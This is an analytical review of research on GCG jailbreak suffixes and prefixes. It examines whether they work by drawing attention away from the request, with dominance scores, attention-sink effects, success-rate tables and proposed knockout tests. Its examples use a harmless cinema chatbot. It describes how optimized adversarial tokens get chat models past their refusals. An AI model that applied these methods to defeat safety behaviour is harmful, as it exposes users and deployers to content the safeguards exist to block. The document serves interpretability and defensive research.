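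Ben-Tov and colleagues also found that in Gemma2-2B, an open Google model, the suffix's contribution had no correlation with universality in the first and last layers and the strongest correlation in layers 18 to 21. This suggests that the last layer is a poor place to measure attention, although it doesn't directly test the *AttnGCG* score because they measured contributions, not weights. The model's structure also gives reason to expect this result, since no layer follows the last one and what a position takes in there can affect only the prediction made at that position.

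Heads within one model can differ just as much. *Surgery* (2026) compares how much weight two heads of Llama3-8B-Instruct put on the token that attracts the most. The weight is high for the first head of layer 32, the model's last layer, and low for the first head of layer 1.

In one translation experiment, the choice of layer and the step at which attention was read both made a large difference. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, trained a transformer to translate German into English and used its attention weights to guess which German word each English word came from. They scored the guesses against a reference alignment, using an error rate from 0 (perfect) to 100 (worst). The best layer had an error rate of 47.7 when they read the weights at the step that produces the English word, and 29.8 when they read them one step later, with the English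 word as input. The average over all layers was about 68 in both cases, so averaging would have hidden both the useful layer and the effect of the reading position.

### Transformed vectors and the dominance score

Each term of the sum that gives a head's output is a transformed vector:

$$t_{j \to i}^{h} = a_{i,j}^{h}\, v_j^{h} W_O^{h}$$

Here $h$ is the head. As before, the formula leaves out normalization. It also leaves out a constant term that some models add. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring a token's contribution by the length, or norm, of this vector.

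Length still ignores direction, however. Two long vectors that point in opposite directions cancel each other, and neither leaves much in the output. Ben-Tov and colleagues therefore compare each group's contribution with the total. Let $y_i$ be the attention layer's whole output at position $i$, the sum of the transformed vectors of all tokens in all heads. The dominance score of a group $G$ is

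$$D_G = \frac{\left(\sum_{j \in G}\sum_h t_{j \to i}^{h}\right) \cdot y_i}{\lVert y_i \rVert^2}$$

where $i$ is the last template token. To compute it, a program adds up the group's transformed vectors over its tokens and the layer's heads, takes the dot product with the total output and divides by the total's squared length. Geometrically, it projects the group's vector onto the line of the total and expresses the length of the projection as a fraction of the total. Each layer has its own score.

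If we split the prompt into groups, with each token in exactly one group, the groups' vectors add up to $y_i$. Their dot products with $y_i$ then add up to $y_i \cdot y_i$, the squared length in the denominator, so the scores sum to 1. A group's score is also the sum of its tokens' scores, so the score of a long suffix includes everything it contributes, without the averaging that favours short groups.

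This example uses invented numbers for one head and three tokens. In the table, "value output" means the value vector multiplied by the output matrix.

| Token | Weight | Value output | Transformed vector | Length | Dominance score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.06, 0) | 0.06 | 0.07 |
| B | 0.3 | (2, 1) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| C | 0.1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.1) | 0.10 | 0.07 |

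The total output is (0.66, 0.4), and its squared length is 0.596. For B, the dot product is 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.516, and dividing by 0.596 gives 0.87. The scores in the table add up to 1.01 because of rounding. A has most of the weight but contributes only 7% of the output, while B has half as much weight and contributes 87%. C's transformed vector is longer than A's, but their scores are almost equal because C's vector points further from the total's direction.

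### Attention sinks

Token A behaves like an attention sink, a token that collects a lot of weight but adds little to the head's output. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, treats this mismatch between weight and contribution as the defining property. It reports that in LLaMA and other widely used models, the first token often gets the most weight in 98% of heads. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) measured the first token's value vector in five open models and found that its median length was between 5% and 30% of the length of a typical value vector in the same head.

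A head's weights must add up to 1 even when the head has nothing useful to collect, and a sink gives it somewhere to put them. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the result as a gate. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is approximately

$$(1 - a_{\text{sink}}) \sum_{j \neq \text{sink}} \tilde{a}_j\, v_j$$

where $\tilde{a}_j$ is token $j$'s share of the weight that the sink leaves over. The sink's weight sets the size of the output, and the remaining weights set its content.

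Attention sinks make raw weights hard to interpret because they receive a lot of weight but contribute little to a head's output. Suppose a head gives 0.90 to a sink, 0.06 to a suffix and 0.04 to a request. The suffix seems unimportant, although it has 60% of the weight outside the sink. Now suppose the sink's weight falls to 0.50, while the suffix's rises to 0.30 and the request's to 0.20. The suffix's weight has risen fivefold, but so has the request's. A rise in attention to the suffix is evidence that the request has lost influence only if the request's own contribution falls.

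Treating sinks as inert is an approximation. *Contribution Weights* (2026) finds that the value vectors of sinks oppose those of meaningful tokens and partly cancel them. A head's output vector is shortest when the sink's attention weight is well below 1. If the sink only diluted the other tokens, the output would keep shrinking as that weight approached 1.

Such opposition produces a negative dominance score. If A's value output in the example changes to (−0.5, 0) and everything else stays the same, the total becomes (0.3, 0.4), and the scores are −0.36 for A, 1.20 for B and 0.16 for C. The scores still sum to 1, but they are not strictly shares, because one is negative and another exceeds 1. B's score rises from 0.87 to 1.20 even though its transformed vector is unchanged, so a high score for a suffix may partly reflect cancellation by other tokens.

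Attention weights alone don't show whether a token with a sink's pattern of attention contributes to the output. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) examined models that process images as well as text. In several model families, sinks within the image took between 29% and 77% of the attention going to the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the length of the output, and removing their contribution barely changed the output's direction. In Gemma-4, however, tokens with the same attention pattern supplied most of the output.

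An earlier study by Kobayashi and colleagues suggests which tokens' weights are most likely to mislead. It analysed BERT, a transformer from 2018 that classifies and fills in text, on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Punctuation and the marker that separates two paragraphs had very large weights but generally small contributions. For the separator, the rank correlation between the weight and the length of the value output was −0.69, so the output tended to be shorter where the weight was larger. For ordinary words the correlation was −0.06, so their weights are less misleading. The template tokens in a chat prompt include many markers like the separator.

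They also found that rarer words had longer value outputs (a rank correlation of 0.75), while attention weights were almost unrelated to word frequency. If chat models work the same way, attention weights could understate the contribution of a suffix made of unusual fragments. This is a conjecture, since BERT has no suffixes of this kind and differs from chat models in many ways.

### Does attention explain a model's output?

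Researchers disagreed about what attention weights mean before GCG existed. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested classifiers that use a recurrent network to read a text word by word in both directions, then combine the results with a single attention layer. They reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, words with high weights should also be important by other measures, and moving the weight to other words should change the prediction.

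Attention weights did not reliably match other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights could lead to the same prediction. On film reviews, the rank correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance was 0.37, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation between attention and the effect of removing each word was about 0.3. In one negative review, the original weights stressed "waste" and a constructed set stressed "was", but the classifier's output was 0.01 in both cases.

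Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the evidence on correlations but objected to the constructed weights. Jain and Wallace had inserted these by hand, separately for every review, without changing the rest of the network. A trained model computes its weights using parameters learned together with all the others, so there may be no model that would produce the constructed ones. The classifier also reduces each review, which averages 179 tokens, to one number, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same number. Even when another explanation exists, the original isn't necessarily false.

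They then trained complete models to imitate the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked, so alternative weights do exist, but they could not differ from the original as much as weights set by hand. Wiegreffe and Pinter passed different sets of weights to a simple classifier that sees each word without its context. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 with the original weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to differ, so the original weights contained information about which words matter.

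Much of the disagreement between the two papers is about what counts as an explanation, and they differ less on the facts than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter separate a plausible account, which makes sense to a reader, from a faithful one, which describes how the model reached its output, and they warn against treating attention as the one faithful account. Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, changed the attention weights in trained classifiers and came to a similar view, that attention predicts importance but noisily. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) points out that both sides of the dispute argue mainly from experiments, which makes it risky to extend their conclusions to other kinds of model.

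Attention capture is a claim about why the chatbot gives away the ending, so it needs a faithful explanation. The 2019 classifiers were also an easier case than chat models, because they had one attention layer close to the output, while a chat model has many layers of attention heads with feedforward networks between them.

Jain and Wallace found that the correlation between attention weights and gradients on film reviews rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simpler one that processes each word separately. A likely reason is that a recurrent network mixes neighbouring words before attention is applied, so the weight on a position reflects more than one word. This finding carries over well to transformers, which also mix positions. By a middle layer, attention has already moved information from the request into the vectors at the suffix's positions,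 so some of what the last template token takes from them may be information about the request. Both the attention score and the dominance score would attribute all of it to the suffix.

Kobayashi and colleagues' norm-based analysis can measure what a token adds to an attention layer's output, because that output is the sum of the transformed vectors. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives the separator large weights, yet changing those weights hardly affects its predictions, as one would expect if the separator adds almost nothing. In the translation experiment, replacing weights with vector lengths lowered the best layer's error rate from 29.8 to 25.0. But the analysis doesn't settle the question in dispute, which is how much a token affects the final reply, because later layers may amplify, cancel or make no use of what one layer adds.

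### What each measure can support

An attention score can support a claim about where attention weight goes if it is reported with the layer, the heads, the reading position and a comparison prompt. It cannot show how much the suffix contributes, but it may be a useful stand-in where someone has checked it against contributions. Ben-Tov and colleagues did such a check by replacing the dominance score with a statistic based on the largest 1% of attention weights from the suffix to the last template token, and they found a similar relation to universality. *AttnGCG* treats the shift in attention as the key reason that jailbreaks succeed, but its own results include an attack that leaves the request with less attention than *AttnGCG* does and succeeds less often. The paper's explanation is that a model that gives too little attention to the request writes something irrelevant.

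The dominance score can support the claim that a suffix supplies most of an attention layer's output at one position. Dividing by the squared length makes layers comparable but discards the size of their outputs, so a layer that scores 0.9 may barely change the residual stream. Averaging over layers gives such a layer the same weight as one that changes the stream a great deal.

The score also measures a contribution along the total output, regardless of how that output affects the reply. If only the second coordinate in the original example affected whether the reply began with "Sure", C would supply 0.1 of the 0.4 in that coordinate, or a quarter, although its dominance score is only 7%. To allow for this, Ben-Tov and colleagues let another direction replace $y_i$ in the formula. One variant used the average difference between successful and failed attacks and gave a similar relation to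 universality. Their main score concerns magnitude, however, and they leave open which directions the suffix strengthens and what the feedforward networks do with them.

Even a dominance score close to 1 does not show that the suffix's contribution caused the model to answer. Testing this requires changing the contribution, by attention knockout or activation patching, and checking whether the reply changes.

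## How suffix tokens draw attention away from the request

Any text added to a prompt takes some attention weight from the request, so the evidence for attention capture is how much more weight adversarial tokens take than ordinary text does.

### Competition within one head

Write $z_j$ for token $j$'s score, the scaled dot product of query and key that goes into the softmax. (The attention score that *AttnGCG* defines is an average of the weights that come out.) Suppose that a prompt already contains some tokens and we add others. Each group has its own sum:

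$$Z_{\text{old}} = \sum_{j \in \text{old}} e^{z_j} \qquad\qquad Z_{\text{new}} = \sum_{j \in \text{new}} e^{z_j}$$

Before the addition, an old token's weight is $a_j = e^{z_j} / Z_{\text{old}}$. Afterwards the numerator is the same, but the denominator has grown to $Z_{\text{old}} + Z_{\text{new}}$. The new weight is therefore

$$a'_j = a_j \cdot \frac{Z_{\text{old}}}{Z_{\text{old}} + Z_{\text{new}}}$$

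*Attention Is Where You Attack* (Srivastava and Panda, 2026) states this as a lemma and notes that the factor is always below 1, because $Z_{\text{new}}$ is positive for any added tokens.

As an invented example, suppose four tokens from the cinema visitor's request each have a score of 2, and one other token has a score of 3. Then $Z_{\text{old}} = 4e^2 + e^3 \approx 49.6$. The table shows the effect of adding either four filler tokens with a score of 0 or four tokens with a score of 4.

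| Added tokens | $Z_{\text{new}}$ | Factor | Request's weight | Other old token's weight | Added tokens' weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% | – |
| Four with score 0 | 4 | 0.93 | 55% | 37% | 7% |
| Four with score 4 | 218 | 0.19 | 11% | 7% | 81% |

The filler lowers the request's share of the head's attention by about five percentage points. Any extra text causes some of this dilution. The tokens in the last row receive most of the head's weight because their keys match the current query well. In both cases, the request still has about one and a half times the weight of the other original token.

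Because the softmax uses exponentials, one token with a score of 4 counts for as much as 55 tokens with a score of 0. About 218 filler tokens would therefore reduce the request's share of attention to the same 11%. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) shows that length has this effect in practice too. In prefix tuning, which adapts a model to a task by training extra vectors that its attention heads attend to alongside the prompt, it finds that longer prefixes move the attention pattern further from the original. So a small share for the request doesn't show that the added tokens have special keys.

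### Where the formula stops being exact

The formula assumes that the query and the old keys don't change. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) notes that for trained prefixes this holds only within one layer, because a prefix at a lower layer changes the queries, keys and values in the layers above.

A suffix leaves the request's keys unchanged in every layer. But the template tokens can attend to the suffix, so from the second layer on, the query at the last template token may differ from what it would have been without the suffix. A changed query can directly lower the request's attention scores, even if the suffix tokens receive little weight. The suffix also moves the template tokens further from the request, and in most current models distance affects the scores. If the request loses attention in a middle layer, competition from the suffix's keys may therefore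 be only part of the reason.

### Weight and content

The same algebra gives the head's output. Let $\lambda = Z_{\text{new}} / (Z_{\text{old}} + Z_{\text{new}})$ be the weight of the added tokens, $o_{\text{old}}$ the output without them, and $o_{\text{new}}$ the output the head would produce if it could read nothing else. Then

$$\text{output} = (1 - \lambda)\, o_{\text{old}} + \lambda\, o_{\text{new}}$$

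The output moves along a straight line from the old output towards the added tokens' output. In the last row of the table, it has moved 81% of the way.

An added token can move the output far only if its key matches the query, and its value determines where the output moves. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* makes the same distinction for trained prefixes. If the four tokens with a score of 4 had values close to zero, as attention sinks do, the head's output would shrink to 19% of its former size and keep its direction. The request would lose most of its influence in that head, although the suffix would add almost nothing to the output.

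### Attention during the search

*AttnGCG* tracked attention in the last layer of Llama-2-7B-Chat during a plain GCG search. The suffix's attention score rose throughout the search, along with the attack success rate. The scores of the request and the system prompt mostly fell, most clearly in the first 50 steps.

The request's average score fell 22%, from 0.0584 with the starting suffix to 0.0456 after GCG. The choice of tokens can explain only this drop. Adding the starting row of exclamation marks had already lowered the score by more.

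Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, repeated the observation on four newer models with a measure closer to the formula. For every head in every layer, they summed the weight that the last template token gives to the request, then divided it by the same head's sum when the request has no suffix. If competition were the only effect, this ratio would equal $Z_{\text{old}} / (Z_{\text{old}} + Z_{\text{new}})$. Over 100 AdvBench requests, the median ratio on Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 at the start of the search to about 0.3 at the end. By the formula, $Z_{\text{new}}$ grew from about a quarter of $Z_{\text{old}}$ to more than twice $Z_{\text{old}}$. This estimate is rough, since the queries change as well, but dilution can't explain the growth because the suffix stayed the same length.

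Hu and colleagues also tested this by replacing a random portion of the added tokens in finished attacks with the letter "x". The more of the original tokens they left in place, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received. The same pattern appeared with readable jailbreaks produced without gradient search.

A drop in attention to the request did not guarantee that an attack would succeed. The ratio dropped on all four models, but in a separate run with nearly the same settings, GCG succeeded on 63% of requests with Qwen2.5-7B and only 11% with Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama model's attention apparently moved away from the request even though most of the attacks ended in refusals.

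*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) looked at successful attacks on a Llama model layer by layer and found that, in the later layers, the suffix receives more attention than the request. The pattern is different when the adversarial tokens come before the request.

### Six kinds of suffix on the same requests

These measurements all use attention weights, and most of them compare a suffix with filler or with an earlier version of itself. Ben-Tov and colleagues used the dominance score, which also includes the value vectors, and compared GCG suffixes with several kinds of ordinary text. They followed each of 30 harmful requests with six kinds of suffix, all roughly 20 tokens long. The examples here are harmless and use the cinema chatbot.

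| Kind of suffix | What it contains | Example for the cinema chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Random characters or unrelated words | "lantern walnut bicycle" and so on |
| Pointless | A statement unconnected with the request | A fact about honeybees |
| Styling | An instruction about form | "Use short sentences" |
| Benign injection | An emphatic demand for a harmless opening | A demand to begin by greeting the visitor |
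| Adversarial injection | An emphatic demand to agree and cooperate | A demand to begin with "Sure" and give the ending |
| GCG | Tokens found by search | An unreadable string |

The adversarial injections are handwritten jailbreaks that ask in plain English for the affirmative opening GCG searches for, so comparing them with GCG suffixes shows whether any text with that purpose would dominate as much. The experiment used Gemma2-2B and 100 GCG suffixes, chosen to range from weak to strong. Each prompt's score was an average over the upper half of the model's layers.

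GCG suffixes had dominance scores more than 1.5 times those of the other kinds, including handwritten jailbreaks. All the suffixes were about the same length, so dilution cannot explain the gap. The request also contributed far less with a GCG suffix than with any other kind. The combined score of the suffix and the request was unusually high, which suggests that the fixed tokens before the request lost influence as well.

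Averaging over all layers gave a similar result. GCG suffixes also stood out when the comparison used harmless requests from AlpacaEval, a public set of everyday instructions. This was a useful check because the model is free to follow a styling instruction attached to a harmless request, so an ordinary suffix could have a large influence there.

To see where in the model this happens, Ben-Tov and colleagues plotted one harmful request twice, once with a row of exclamation marks, which failed, and once with a GCG suffix, which succeeded. The GCG suffix dominated the output at the last template token after layer 15 of the model's 26, and in some layers it accounted for nearly all of that output. The request's contribution had begun to fade earlier, after layer 7.

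Competition within a single layer does not easily explain that order of events, because the request would lose weight at the same moment the suffix gained it. Two other explanations are possible, though both are hypotheses about one plotted example. The suffix may change the template tokens' vectors in early layers, so that their queries match the request's keys less well. Or earlier template tokens may take in information from the suffix and pass it on to the last one, in which case the dominance score would credit that contribution to the template tokens and understate the suffix's influence.

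### Failed suffixes

GCG produces many suffixes that fail. Comparing successful suffixes with these is stricter than comparing them with ordinary text, because both come from the same search. Ben-Tov and colleagues split the GCG prompts into three groups: those where the attack succeeded, those where the model agreed and then refused, and those where the attack failed without the model agreeing first. For the cinema chatbot, a response in the second group would be "Sure, I'll help you. I can't reveal endings."

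In successful attacks, the suffix had a high dominance score and the request contributed very little. Failed GCG suffixes also tended to have high scores, but their scores varied widely. Because strong dominance occurs in failed attacks too, a high score is not enough to predict the reply to a given request.

Ben-Tov and colleagues measured dominance at the last template token, before the model had generated anything, so the reply cannot have caused the differences they found. If they had measured it after the model wrote "Sure", the model might have attended to different tokens because it was already writing an answer.

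*AttnGCG* also reports the request's attention score under several attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat, including two that don't use gradient search. ICA puts an example of a harmful question and its answer in the prompt, and AutoDAN evolves readable jailbreaks through repeated rewriting. The success rates are based on GPT-4's judgements.

| Prompt | Request's attention score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
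| Request alone | 0.0771 | 0% |
| ICA | 0.0536 | 0% |
| GCG | 0.0456 | 48% |
| GCG with a reward for attention to the suffix | 0.0417 | 58% |
| AutoDAN | 0.0119 | 35% |

*AttnGCG* cites the contrast between ICA and AutoDAN as evidence that low attention to the request is linked to success, but the full set of rows supports this less strongly. ICA lowers the request's attention score by 30% and never succeeds, while AutoDAN lowers it by 85% but succeeds less often than either gradient search. If very low attention leads to irrelevant replies, success may rise as attention falls and then drop when attention gets too low. The pattern could also be a coincidence, since there are only five data points, from methods that differ in nearly every respect.

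### Why might the search end in attention capture?

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that, averaged over many GCG runs on Gemma2-2B, the suffix's dominance grew as the search went on, even though GCG's loss contains no term for attention. This could have several causes, and these observations can't confirm any of them.

In the formula for the head's output, a higher weight on the suffix helps the attacker twice, since it amplifies the suffix's content and reduces the request's. Suppose that a head's old output pushes the model towards "I'm sorry" with a strength of 2, and that the suffix's values push towards "Sure" with a strength of 1. With the filler's weight of 0.07, the net push is 0.93 × (−2) + 0.07 × 1, or about −1.8, and the model refuses. With a weight of 0.81, it is 0.19 × (−2) + 0.81 × 1, or about +0.4. A suffix that kept the filler's weight would need values about 30 times as strong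 to reach the same result. One hypothesis, then, is that a search that keeps whichever token lowers the loss tends to collect tokens with well-matched keys, although the loss has no term for them. The numbers are invented, and a real model adds up many heads and layers, so the example shows only that the search could favour such tokens.

*AttnGCG* proposes that a model that attends closely to a harmful request also attends to its safety instructions and refuses, and that the suffix prevents this by drawing attention to itself. The paper's evidence is that the scores of the request and the system prompt rise and fall together. But the softmax would produce that pattern even if the hypothesis were false. In the worked example, the request and the other old token lose weight by exactly the same factor, though neither has anything to do with safety.

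Distraction from a system prompt also cannot fully explain the results on Llama 2. In the main experiments, the model had no system prompt and refused every plain request, yet GCG succeeded on 48% of them. With Meta's standard safety prompt added, a longer search succeeded on 46%. If distraction is the mechanism on this model, the suffix must often reduce the influence of the request itself.

A third possibility is that the suffix works partly as an instruction. Chat models learn to follow instructions in the user's message, so tokens that resemble a demand for agreement may attract attention for the same reason that they make "Sure" more likely. Capture would then be a side effect of finding such tokens. One GCG suffix that Ben-Tov and colleagues print does contain recognizable words about agreeing, and they describe their handwritten jailbreaks as strong hijackers too. Searches that started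 from a handwritten jailbreak ended with stronger capture than those that started from exclamation marks. But the handwritten jailbreaks had much lower dominance than GCG suffixes, so ordinary instruction-following is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

The target opening may also limit how far the request's influence can fall. To write "Sure, here is how the film ends", the model needs the word "film" from the request. *AttnGCG* says that, for this reason, the ordinary GCG loss keeps attention to the request from falling too low. This effect should be weaker at the last template token, where the model only has to predict "Sure". That might explain why the request's contribution almost disappears at that token on Gemma2-2B, while its attention score on Llama 2, averaged over all the tokens of the opening, falls by only 22% during the search. The two studies also used different models,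 layers and measures, any of which could account for the gap.

### Why this is not yet evidence of cause

Attention to the suffix rises as a GCG search runs, but so does the success rate, while the loss falls and the suffix looks less and less like the row of exclamation marks it started as. Any property of the suffix that changes steadily during the search will correlate with success, whether or not it contributes to that success.

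Replacing part of the suffix with "x" has a similar limitation. This intervention removes the tokens' values along with their keys, so if the attack then fails, the cause could be the lost attention or the lost content.

*AttnGCG* illustrates its explanation with attention maps for one harmful request, where attention to the request is much higher in a failed attack than in a successful one. Plain GCG produced the failed suffix, and the version that rewards attention to the suffix produced the successful one, both after 60 steps. Because the second method was designed to produce the pattern in the maps, the comparison can't show whether plain GCG also draws attention away from the request when it succeeds.

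The comparison of six kinds of suffix avoids most of these problems because it controls for length and uses measurements taken before the reply begins. But it still compares different strings. A GCG suffix differs from a handwritten demand in its keys, its values and its effect on every template token that attends to it, and any of these differences could explain why it succeeds.

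## How the position of the tokens changes the attention pattern

Nearly all measurements of attention capture come from tokens that follow the request. GCG can also search for tokens to place before the request. On average, these adversarial prefixes succeed nearly as often as suffixes, but the attention pattern in successful attacks is different.

### What each position can reach

A position reads only itself and earlier positions, so the order of the text determines which tokens can affect which.

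| | Prefix | Suffix |
|---|---|---|
| Can read the request | No | Yes |
| Request's tokens can read it | Yes | No |
| Template tokens and reply can read it | Yes | Yes |
| Text between it and the template tokens | The request | None |

In the cinema example, a suffix comes after "Tell me how the film ends", so its vectors can depend on the words "film" and "ends", and its keys and values can differ between requests. A prefix's vectors depend only on the prefix and the text before it, so they are the same in every layer whether the visitor asks about the ending or the running time. A prefix can still suit one request better than another, because the search chose its tokens using a particular request.

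A prefix can change the request's vectors, so any later token that attends to the request also takes in information from the prefix. *On the Runway Cascade of Transformers for Language Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the direct path between two tokens from the indirect paths through the tokens between them. The later token's attention weight on the earlier one controls only the direct path. When the later token attends to a token in between, it receives that token's information mixed with the earlier token's and cannot separate the two.

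### Success rates in the two positions

In *Beyond Suffixes*, Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan ran GCG on five open models with about 7 billion parameters each, using 100 AdvBench requests. With the same objective, they optimized one set of tokens as prefixes and another as suffixes, then tested each set in both positions. GPT-4 graded the replies from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. The columns headed "either" count a request if the same tokens worked in at least one of the two positions.

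| Model | Prefix search, tested as prefix | Prefix search, either | Suffix search, tested as suffix | Suffix search, either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 10% | 15% | 11% | 12% |
| Qwen2.5 | 60% | 61% | 45% | 46% |
| Mistral | 71% | 80% | 94% | 94% |
| Llama 2 | 35% | 36% | 40% | 41% |
| Vicuna | 83% | 99% | 91% | 97% |

Prefixes succeeded on 52% of requests on average and suffixes on 56% when each was tested in the position where the search had placed it. The gap varied widely between models, with prefixes 15 points ahead on Qwen and suffixes 23 points ahead on Mistral. By a rough calculation, these are the only two gaps in the table that chance would not easily produce with 100 requests.

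The "either" columns give the attacker two attempts instead of one, so their figures can't be lower than the rate for a single position. They would be higher even if position made no difference, as long as success depended partly on luck. For example, an attack with a 40% chance in each of two independent attempts succeeds at least once 64% of the time. A fair comparison would give the suffix a second attempt too, with tokens from a separate search. Repeating the same prompt would add nothing, since the models always output the most probable next token. Eddoubi and colleagues correctly conclude that testing in a single position underestimates the risk, but any test that allows only one attempt also underestimates it.

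Position had its largest effect when tokens optimized on one model were tested on another. On Vicuna, suffixes from the other four models succeeded on 15% to 25% of requests when placed after the request. Also allowing the same tokens before the request raised the success rate by 36 to 49 percentage points. Prefixes from those four models succeeded on 48% to 54% of requests when placed before the request.

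A second attempt alone is unlikely to explain gains of that size. But the rates for prefixes are so similar across the four source models that the particular tokens may hardly matter, and Vicuna may comply with a request when almost any unreadable text precedes it. The study doesn't include a run with random prefixes, which would test this.

### Tokens inside the request

*SlotGCG* (Jeong, Jeong et al., 2026) also tested positions inside the request. A request of $L$ tokens has $L + 1$ places where other tokens could go, counting both ends, which the paper calls slots. For 50 AdvBench requests on Llama-2-7B-Chat, the researchers put five adversarial tokens in each slot in turn and ran a short GCG search there. The slot with the lowest loss varied from request to request and was never the one at the end.

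This result is less decisive than it sounds, because the best of many searches will usually beat any particular one. If each request had 15 equally good slots, the last slot would be best by chance in about three of 50 requests, and in about 3% of such experiments it would never be best. The end of the request therefore seems to be a poor place for a short search on this model, but the scan doesn't show that any other slot is good in general.

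Jeong and colleagues then compared ordinary GCG with a version that spreads the tokens over several slots. The success rate rose by 20 to 28 points on three Llama models, for example from 52% to 80% on Llama-2-7B. It did not change on Mistral (86%) or Qwen (68%), and it rose by six points on Vicuna, or three requests out of 50. These gains do not follow the pattern of the prefix results, where tokens at the front worked better on Qwen and no position was clearly better on Llama 2. No position seems to be best for all models.

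Spreading the tokens out also breaks up the wording of the request, as if the cinema visitor had typed gibberish between "how the" and "film ends". This might itself make the request harder for the model to recognize as one it should refuse, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of position.

The slot where the tokens are inserted also affects how much attention they get. Jeong and colleagues measured the attention weight that the template tokens gave to the inserted tokens in the upper half of the layers, before and after the search. For most requests, the two measurements correlated across slots at between 0.4 and 0.9, so much of the difference between slots existed before the search changed any tokens. Slots with more attention also tended to end with a lower loss, which suggests that attention and success are linked across positions too, at least on this model.

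### Attention to a successful prefix

The results for prefixes are harder to reconcile with that explanation. Eddoubi and colleagues computed the *AttnGCG* attention score, the average attention weight from the reply's tokens to a given part of the prompt, at every layer for successful attacks. Successful suffixes received more attention than the request in later layers, but with successful prefixes the reply's attention stayed mainly on the request at most layers. Earlier layers attended more to the adversarial tokens. The paper shows this for Llama 2 and reports the same trend for the other four models, using curves without numerical values.

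This limits the explanation in *AttnGCG* that attacks work by drawing attention to the adversarial tokens. Successful prefixes don't dominate attention in the later layers, so jailbreaks don't always require this. The explanation can therefore hold at most for suffixes. It may well hold for them, since Eddoubi and colleagues plotted no failed attacks, and their curves can't show whether attention differs between successful and failed attacks in either position.

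Suffixes are closer to the reply than prefixes, which could explain part of the contrast between them. Comparing ordinary text in both positions would show how much of it distance explains. Distance cannot explain why GCG suffixes dominated more than other kinds of suffix in the experiment by Ben-Tov and colleagues, because all the suffixes were in the same position.

The score may also exaggerate the contrast. It is an average per token, so a prefix longer than the request can have a lower score and still receive more attention in total. It leaves out the last template token and the value vectors, so it could miss some of the prefix's influence.

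Hu and colleagues report that attention to the request can fall even when all the added text comes before it. One of their attacks, many-shot jailbreaking, starts the prompt with a long series of invented exchanges in which an assistant complies, then gives the request. When they replaced parts of this added text with "x", the pattern was the same as for GCG suffixes.

The two findings are compatible because Hu and colleagues compared the request's attention with what it receives on its own, whereas Eddoubi and colleagues compared it with the attention to the adversarial tokens. Suppose each request token has a weight of 0.04 without an attack and 0.02 with a prefix, and each prefix token has 0.01. The request has lost half its attention but still has twice as much per token as the prefix.

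### Influence through the request's own tokens

A successful prefix that receives little attention in later layers could still have a large indirect influence through the request. The request's tokens would absorb information from the prefix in early layers, and the template tokens would receive that information when they attend to the request in later layers.

Some invented numbers show how much an attention measure could miss. Suppose that by a middle layer 30% of what the request's vectors contain has come from the prefix. The last template token then gives 0.80 of its weight to the request, 0.05 to the prefix and 0.15 to other tokens. The attention weights credit the prefix with 5%. If all the value vectors have the same length and direction, its actual share of what the template token takes in is

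$$0.05 + 0.80 \times 0.30 = 0.29$$

which is almost six times as much. With a suffix the error goes the other way, so even if a prefix and a suffix had the same influence, an attention score would make the suffix look stronger and the prefix look weaker.

The indirect route matters only if the request's vectors contain something that affects whether the model refuses. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives some evidence that they do. In three chat models, the vectors at the request's last token grouped mainly by whether the request was harmful, while those at the last template token grouped by whether the model refused. When Zhao and colleagues took the direction that separates harmful from harmless requests and added it to the tokens of harmless ones, Llama-3-8B refused up to 94% of them. The effect was much weaker on Llama 2 and Qwen2.

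A prefix would have to do the opposite and make a request look less harmful. Zhao and colleagues also moved the vectors of harmful requests in that direction, after appending a question about whether the request could cause harm, and the models began to answer "No". This makes the indirect route plausible, but they edited the vectors directly, and the only GCG attacks in the study were suffixes.

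Eddoubi and colleagues found early-layer attention from the reply to the prefix. This isn't direct evidence for the indirect route either, because that route requires the request's tokens to attend to the prefix, which their score doesn't measure. Information from the prefix might instead reach the reply directly in early layers, or through template tokens that attended to the prefix before the reply began.

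### How to test the indirect route

Attention knockout could separate these possibilities. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023) used the method to trace how two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, complete factual statements. When the last position was blocked from attending to the statement's subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the model's prediction fell by up to 60%.

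For adversarial prefixes, the experiment would start from successful attacks and block attention in two separate runs.

| Tokens that can no longer read the prefix | Route that remains | Result if the influence is mainly indirect | Result if it is mainly direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request's tokens | Template tokens and reply read the prefix directly | The model refuses | The model still answers |
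| The template tokens and the reply | They read the request's altered vectors | The model still answers | The model refuses |

In the first run, the request's vectors are roughly what they would be without the prefix, apart from any effect of their shifted position. The attack would need both routes if the model refused in both runs, while either route would be enough if it answered in both.

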